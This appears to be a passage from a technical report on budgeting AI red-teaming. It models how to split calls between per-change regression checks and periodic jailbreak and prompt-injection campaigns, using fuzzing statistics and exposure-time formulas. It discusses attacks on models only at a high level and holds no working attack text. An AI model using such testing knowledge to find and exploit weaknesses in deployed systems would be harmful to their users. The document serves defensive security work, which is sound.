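Suppose a campaign has made 200,000 attempts and 6 kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance of a new kind on the next attempt is 6/200,000, or about one in 33,000, so another 100,000 attempts should find about 3 new kinds. This forecast is slightly high because each discovery leaves fewer kinds to find. If 4 other kinds have appeared exactly twice, the next term in the formula reduces the forecast to about 2.

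The developer can set a threshold in advance, such as stopping a search when another 100,000 attempts are expected to find less than one new kind of weakness. After 200,000 attempts, the search would stop if no more than one kind had been seen exactly once. It helps to count serious weaknesses separately, because a steady supply of trivial ones could otherwise keep the campaign going.

#### What the estimate leaves out

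The estimate applies only to continuing the same search. Even if an attacker model has stopped finding new kinds of prompt injection, an expert or a different model might still find one within an hour. A low estimate is therefore a reason to change methods, and a reason to end the campaign only once the estimate is low for every affordable method.

When the campaign ends also depends on how the tester defines a kind of attack. If every rewording counts as a new kind, nearly every kind will appear only once and the campaign will never end, but if all role-playing attacks count as one kind, it may end too soon. The tester should write down the definition before starting and have a person check every kind that appears only once, because a judge's false alarms can look like rare discoveries.

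The most serious problem is that a good search adapts, while the simple formula assumes that the chance of reaching a given bug stays the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that build new inputs from each interesting one, so this chance rises during the campaign. They found that estimators that assume a constant chance substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who relied on one might need a campaign many times longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

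Adaptive red-teaming probably has the same bias, plus another. When an attacker model finds an attack that works, it tends to repeat it. That kind of attack soon has two or more successes and no longer counts toward f₁, even though the repeats give no information about what other kinds exist.

One way to reduce both problems is to divide the campaign into separate runs that start from scratch and share no findings. Each run can adapt freely, and the tester counts runs instead of attempts. In the running example, the tester could split 2,000,000 calls into 40 runs of 50,000. If 6 kinds turn up in exactly one run each, another run should find about 6/40, or 0.15, new kinds, which is about one new kind per 333,000 calls. However, this duplicates some work, since every run has to rediscover the easy weaknesses, and the forecast still applies only to runs of the same length and method.

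### Turning findings into fixes and tests

A successful attack from a campaign is often long and includes irrelevant details. Before adding it to the replay set, the tester should remove parts one at a time to find out what makes it work, then measure how often the shorter version succeeds. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovery into a reusable template. The tester can then insert new requests to produce variants and put some of them in the hidden part of the set.

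The record should also include the version tested, the tools and filters in use, and any earlier turns of the conversation. For an agent, it should include copies of the files or web pages that the agent read. Without these, if the attack later fails, testers may not be able to tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or the test was different.

The developer then has to fix the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They also argue that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one, so a developer without a good reporting channel may pay for a campaign to find a jailbreak that someone would have reported for free.

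Leaving a finding unfixed wastes much of the campaign that produced it. However short the exposure time, users remain at risk until the fix goes live. Every new version will also fail the quick check if an attack in the replay set still works, so the team has to either stop all releases or ignore the alarm. If the team ignores the alarm, the quick check should at least record the attack's usual success rate and raise a new alarm if that rate climbs.

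Leaving an old weakness unfixed also makes the next campaign less useful, because the attacker model may spend most of its calls exploiting it. If a fix will take months, the tester can stop counting that kind of attack as a success, so that the search moves to other kinds.

Finding more weaknesses than the developer can fix is of limited use. If the engineers can fix ten kinds of weakness between campaigns and the first half of a campaign finds fifteen, it may be better to pause, fix the worst ones and use the remaining calls on the repaired system. The testers can then also check whether the fixes withstand an attacker who tries to get around them.

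## Working out the split

A longer quick check lets fewer regressions through, but it delays the next campaign, so any that do get through stay live longer. A simple model shows where these two effects balance in the running example. Its inputs are invented for illustration, and it is better at showing which inputs matter than at giving an exact answer.

### How long a missed regression stays live

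Suppose campaigns run every T months, and a regression slips past the quick check at a random moment between two of them. On average, the next campaign starts T/2 months later. Reliability engineers treat hidden equipment failures much the same way. For example, *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019) measures downtime from the failure to the next inspection.

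The inspections in that model always find the failure, but a campaign may miss a regression. Let r be the chance that one campaign finds it. If r is the same for every campaign, finding a regression takes 1/r campaigns on average. The first comes after T/2, and the other 1/r − 1 each add a full gap:

average exposure time = T/2 + T(1/r − 1) = T(1/r − 1/2)

With r at 0.8, this is 0.75T. The first campaign finds 80% of the regressions, on average half a gap after they appear. Another 16% last for one and a half gaps on average, and the remaining 4% last longer.

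Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use similar reasoning for a whole set of attacks. If each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding an unresolved attack, the chance that the attack survives t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. Their proof also requires that repairs work and that later updates preserve them. A regression breaks the second condition, so the guarantee fails for a system that changes often.

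### The best share for quick checks

Suppose 5% of the 40 monthly changes cause a regression, which makes two a month. Let r be 0.8, and let a quick check of q calls miss this share of regressions:

(1 + q/100)^(−a), with a = 0.4

A check with no calls misses everything, one with 100 calls misses 76%, and one with 10,000 calls misses 16%. The formula's form comes from the scaling laws for repeated attacks, with *a* in place of the scaling exponent.

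Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of live regressions. It is the number that get through each month multiplied by the average number of months each one stays live:

live regressions = 2 × (1 + q/100)^(−0.4) × 0.75T

As before, T is 2,000,000 / (1,000,000 − 40q) months.

| Quick checks' share of budget | Calls per change | Months between campaigns | Regressions missed by the check | Average live regressions |
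|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 2.2 | 27% | 0.91 |
| 28% | 7,070 | 2.8 | 18% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 12,500 | 4.0 | 14% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 22,500 | 20.0 | 11% | 3.4 |

The best share is about 28%. Roughly one regression then gets through every three months and stays live for about two months.

When q is much larger than 100, the best share for quick checks is close to a/(1 + a). Using 1% more calls per check cuts missed regressions by about a%, or 0.4% here. If quick checks take a share s of the budget, moving those extra calls out of the campaign fund lengthens the gap between campaigns by about s/(1 − s)%. The two effects cancel when s/(1 − s) equals a, which gives s = a/(1 + a).

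The shortcut doesn't include the number of regressions, the cost of a campaign or r. If changes cause twice as many regressions, twice as many will be live at every split, but the best split stays the same.

Spending anywhere from 12% to 50% of the budget on quick checks keeps the number of live regressions within about 15% of the minimum, so the 12,500-call check in earlier examples is a reasonable choice if regressions are the only concern. Spending nothing on quick checks, or 90% of the budget, results in at least four times the minimum number of live regressions.

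The developer can improve on equal checks by giving riskier changes more calls. Suppose each of the 20 low-risk changes has a 1% chance of causing a regression, each of the 15 medium-risk ones 6%, and each of the 5 high-risk ones 18%. That still makes two regressions a month. Under the same formula, the best division is about 2,400 calls for a low-risk change, 9,000 for a medium-risk one and 19,900 for a high-risk one. Live regressions fall from 0.76 to 0.65, and the best share of the budget for checks remains 28%. Because returns diminish, a change with ten times the risk should get only about five times as many calls.

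### Adding weaknesses that only campaigns can find

So far, the model covers only regressions that a quick check might catch. Now suppose that each month also brings two new weaknesses that only a campaign can find. A change might create one that no known attack reaches, or an attacker might invent a method that works on the unchanged system. These weaknesses also stay live for 0.75T on average, however long the quick check is.

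| Quick checks' share of budget | Live regressions | Live weaknesses of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 8% | 0.96 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 0.82 | 4.3 |
| 28% | 0.76 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 33 |

The best share falls to about 8%, or 2,000 calls per change. That is slightly too few to try each of 240 stored attacks ten times, so most changes would get little more than a replay of those attacks.

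A developer who doesn't know how often new weaknesses appear could start at about 15%, or 3,750 calls per change. This is within 8% of the minimum if no new weaknesses appear and within 3% if two appear each month.

### How far to trust the answer

The exponent a represents how quickly longer tests reveal regressions, which nobody seems to have measured. Its value is a guess taken from a simulation by Feng and colleagues, where the exponent describes how quickly repeated attempts break requests.

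A wrong guess for a does limited damage. The best share is 16% if a is 0.2 and 44% if a is 0.8. A developer who chose 28% would have about 5% more live regressions than necessary in the first case and about 11% more in the second.

The quick check may also be weaker than the formula implies. In Kato and colleagues' data, regular fuzzing detected only 16% of 968 vulnerabilities on the day they entered the code, while the model's 7,070-call check catches 82%. If a check needs ten times as many calls to do equally well, it misses 45% of regressions at the best split, and the average number live rises to 1.8. The best share falls only slightly, to 26%. The model's estimate of the best split is therefore more reliable than its estimate of the remaining risk.

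The 5% regression rate also lacks good evidence. It implies a regression on about 10% of working days, but the projects in Kato and colleagues' data introduced a known vulnerability on only about 2.3% of project-days. If only 1% of changes cause regressions and two new weaknesses still appear each month, the best share falls from 8% to 3%.

#### Regressions that are hard to find

The assumption that r is the same for every regression is probably the least realistic. Quick checks remove the easy regressions, so those left for the campaign are harder than average. A regression that survives one campaign is likely to be harder still.

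The average chance of discovery can hide long exposure times for regressions that are hard to find. Suppose each campaign has a 95% chance of finding any given regression in four-fifths of the surviving ones, but only a 20% chance for the other fifth. The first campaign still finds 80% of all the regressions on average. But the average exposure time is 1.34T, compared with 0.75T if every regression had an 80% chance of being found, and the hard fifth accounts for two-thirds of the 1.34T.

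Fuzzing data show a similar pattern. Ding and Le Goues found that flaky bugs took a median of 34 days to detect, while other bugs took 4. They describe detection times as exponentially distributed, which is what a constant chance of discovery would produce. But their goodness-of-fit test gave a tiny p-value, which would normally count against that description. An exponential distribution with a median of 5 days would also have a mean of about 7 days, far below the 68 days that Zhu and Böhme reported for regressions in the same service.

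If quick checks make the campaign's work harder, the best split gives them less of the budget. For example, if r falls steadily from 0.8 with no quick checks to 0.5 when they take half the budget, their best share drops from 28% to about 16%.

Even for an unchanging target, r varies with the attacker. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 penetration tests, or simulated break-ins, by AI models. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs and Claude did so in 61%, although an overloaded service cut some of Claude's runs short. Using these rates for r would change the average number of live regressions from 0.76 to 0.68 with Gemini Flash-Lite's rate or 1.15 with Claude's. Successful attacks on this target took only about 30 seconds, so r may be much lower in a campaign against a well-defended language model.

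#### Severity and repair time

Counting weaknesses treats them all as equally serious. A developer can instead weight each one by the harm it could cause. If the two new weaknesses a month are five times as harmful as the two regressions, the best share for quick checks falls from 8% to 3%.

Slow repairs instead favor the quick check. A regression that the quick check catches never goes live, whereas one that a campaign finds stays live until the developer fixes it. With Ding and Le Goues's median repair time of 5.3 days, the quick check's best share in the regression-only model rises from 28% to 30%. Flaky bugs took a median of 43 days to fix, when developers fixed them at all, and a delay that long raises the share to about 38%. The longer delay may be the better comparison, because jailbreaks also often work only some of the time and some fixes require further training.

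### The case for depth

A quick check built from fixed attacks can't adapt as attackers do, so it would have passed many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, which means their scores are too close to perfect to reveal much about further progress. Spending more on such tests would add very little information.

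There is also plenty left to find, judging by the universal jailbreaks the UK AI Security Institute found in every system it tested. Majumdar and Chavan show why this could continue indefinitely. The set of possible attacks grows as a system accepts longer inputs and gains more tools, so a developer might eventually fix each attack and still have others unfixed at any given time.

The economics of fuzzing also support spending on depth. If red-teaming follows Böhme and Falk's law, a modest quick check can handle the old weaknesses, while the search for new ones can use almost any amount of money. According to Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a company considering cost alone should keep fuzzing until the cost of finding and managing the next bug exceeds the cost of responding to a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that a response will be needed. Attackers with state funding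 or political aims may search well past that point.

The problem with this case is that it assumes campaigns find what they look for. If r is only 0.1 for a new type of weakness, the average exposure time is 9.5 gaps, or more than two years with a campaign every 2.8 months. An outsider would probably find the weakness first. More spending on depth is worthwhile only if the searches it funds have a real chance of success.

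### The case for frequency

At the 28% split, the developer makes about 112 changes between campaigns, and any of them could undo an earlier fix. Fuzzing data suggest that new bugs often keep appearing at much the same rate after fuzzing has cleared the old ones. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) found that the rate of bug discoveries fell over time in 94.6% of 562 projects. But 47% of the bugs with a traceable origin predated the project's use of fuzzing, and without those bugs the rate fell in only 51.9% of projects. The older bugs also help to explain the median lifespan of 324 days.

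Early detection may also make repairs faster. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that fixing a defect can take minutes if engineers find it while writing the code, hours if they find it during review, and days once it is in production. The company ran some tests as engineers wrote code, which delivered test results 90% sooner and cut failures after code submission by more than 10%.

These figures come from one company's account of its own programme, and they measure elapsed time rather than effort. For tasks that passed through three or more owners, nearly half the time went on finding the right owner. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects and found no consistent or substantial increase in effort when developers fixed problems later. Shorter exposure is therefore a stronger argument for frequent testing than easier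 repairs.

Early detection makes the cause easier to identify. If a quick check fails, the developer knows which change to examine. If a campaign finds a regression after 112 changes, the developer can test the version halfway through, then keep halving the range. This takes about seven rounds, and each round needs enough attempts to tell whether an unreliable attack works on that version.

A developer who knows which change caused a regression may be able to undo it at once. In *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022), a Mozilla employee describes doing this for regressions with a very large impact. But Mozilla's fuzzers run periodically, not on every bug fix, so a company that values early detection may still save its expensive tests for scheduled runs.

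### What the two sides disagree about

The model can reproduce either preference with suitable inputs:

| Assumption | Mostly depth | Mostly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that cause a regression | 1% | 5% |
| New weaknesses a month that only campaigns find | 2 | 0 |
| Exponent a | 0.2 | 1 |
| Time to fix a campaign's findings | None | One month |
| Best share for quick checks | 2% | 56% |

The case for frequency needs stronger assumptions. Under the shortcut, quick checks should get more than half the budget only if a is greater than 1, which means that doubling the calls more than halves missed regressions. If repairs are slow, the threshold for a is slightly lower. Biroli measured exponents above 1 in long tests of small models, but those exponents described how requests break, and there is no comparable evidence for regressions.

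The frequency result is also fragile. If one new weakness appears every two months and everything else in that column stays the same, the best share for quick checks falls from 56% to about 14%. The main disagreement is therefore about how often serious weaknesses appear that only a campaign can find. In a widely used system with determined attackers, they probably appear often enough to keep the quick checks' share well below half.

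### Advice by type of developer

#### A frontier lab

A company that trains the most capable models should probably give quick checks 5% to 15% of the budget, because it faces skilled attackers and its new models and tools can create weaknesses nobody has seen before.

Even a small share of a large budget can allow a substantial check of each change. Suppose a lab has ten times the example's budget but still makes 40 changes a month, with two regressions and two new weaknesses. The best share for quick checks is then about 5%, or roughly 12,000 calls per change. That would leave enough for a 2,000,000-call campaign about every six days. At that point, continuous searches by several teams make more sense than separate campaigns.

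Those teams should use different methods. According to Microsoft's article, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. This is a judgement from experience, but it fits the model, because repeating one method leaves behind the regressions that method is bad at finding.

The lab should also spend on faster repairs. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a successful attack and falls with the cost of searching for one. Repairing weaknesses twice as fast therefore halves the discovery rate needed to deter the attacker. The model applies only to attackers who weigh costs against gains, so it is less reassuring about those with political aims.

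#### A small firm building on another company's model

Such a firm controls its system prompt, tools, data and perhaps some filters, but not the model's weights. Suppose it has a budget of 50,000 calls a month and makes eight changes a month. A campaign of 2,000,000 calls would use more than three years of that budget, so a campaign of 100,000 calls limited to its own product is more realistic. If the firm leaves the search for new weaknesses in the underlying model to the provider, the regression-only model gives a best share for quick checks of about 27%. That allows 1,700 calls per change and a campaign every 2.8 months.

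With 1,700 calls, the firm can replay 80 stored attacks ten times each and still have 900 calls for new attempts. To save calls, the testing system in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) sends at most one light probe if the product lacks the capability that an attack needs. Otherwise, it starts with mild attacks, tries stronger ones only after a refusal, and stops testing for a type of weakness once it has confirmed one example. One example shows that a weakness exists but not how often an attack on it works, so the firm would need more attempts to compare two versions.

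The provider can change the model even if the firm does nothing. If possible, the firm should stay on a fixed version and run the quick check before moving to a new one. If the provider doesn't offer fixed versions, a weekly check is a reasonable substitute.

The choice of model may matter more than the split, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a wide range of jailbreak costs across models. A firm whose product could cause serious harm would probably gain more by starting with a model that is harder to jailbreak than by adjusting how it tests a weak one.

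#### An open-weight release

The exposure formula doesn't apply to downloaded weights, because the developer can't repair them. The relevant measure is instead the number of weaknesses that remain after the campaigns before release.

If each campaign has an 80% chance of finding any given weakness, one campaign leaves 20% of the weaknesses unfound, two leave 4%, and three leave less than 1%. But with the earlier mixture of easy and hard weaknesses, they leave 20%, 13% and 10%. Repeating the same campaign soon becomes poor value, so each one should use a different method. If quick checks take 8% of the example's budget, six months of funding pays for almost three campaigns.

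The campaigns should include attacks that use the model's internals, since anyone who downloads the weights can use such attacks. Testers should also remove any filters that run outside the model, because users can do the same. During development, quick checks help prevent later changes from undoing repairs, and the final replay should use the exact weights that the developer will publish. After release, the developer can use campaign results to improve the next version and warn people who run the current one. If the developer also hosts the model, it can still repair the hosted version, so the ordinary split applies there.

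### Moving the budget as results arrive

A developer with no test history should start with a full campaign, because the model leaves out weaknesses that existed before testing began. After that, 15% of the budget is a sensible starting point for quick checks.

Each campaign then helps the developer estimate the inputs. For every weakness the campaign finds, the developer can record the repair time and run the attack on older versions to see whether a recent change introduced the weakness. To estimate r, the developer can put known weaknesses back into a test copy of the system without telling the campaign team which ones. If the team finds 24 of 30, r is probably between 0.6 and 0.9 for weaknesses of that kind. To estimate a, the developer can run quick checks of different lengths on known regressions.

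Suppose that after a year with 15% of the budget going to quick checks, the checks have blocked 10 regressions, and campaigns have found 3 more regressions and 9 new weaknesses. The checks missed 3 of the 13 known regressions, or 23%, which matches the formula's prediction for 3,750 calls. There is therefore no reason to change a. New weaknesses appeared about 0.7 times as often as regressions. The model then gives a best share for quick checks of about 10%, or 2,500 calls per change, with a campaign every 2.2 months.

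Twenty-two findings are a small sample, and the difference between 15% and 10% has little effect on the total. The developer could move to 12% and wait for another campaign or two. Larger changes make sense when the evidence is stronger, for instance if campaigns keep finding regressions that a longer quick check would have caught.

Average effort per finding can be a misleading guide to these moves. In Kato and colleagues' simulation, the rule that needed the fewest sessions per vulnerability found only 121 of the 968 vulnerabilities. A rule that needed nearly twice as many sessions per vulnerability found 209, and the additional 88 took about 280 sessions each. A third rule, which chose the number of sessions at random, found 278, and the last 69 took about 2,200 sessions each. Majumdar and Chavan's condition for an optimal budget is that the last unit spent on each funded activity brings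 a benefit equal to its cost. For a developer, this means comparing what the next 100,000 calls would find in quick checks with what they would find in a campaign, and giving more weight to serious weaknesses.

Automatic methods suit faster decisions. Zhang and colleagues use Thompson sampling within a test run to divide calls between covering new areas and pursuing known weak spots, which works because results arrive after every round. A developer who runs five campaigns a year has too few results for an algorithm to set the overall split, so people should review the split after each campaign.

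Old results also become less useful when the system changes substantially. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, this happened to past success rates after a new defence. A developer who moves to a newly trained model can give last year's counts less weight, return to about 15%, and run the next campaign sooner.
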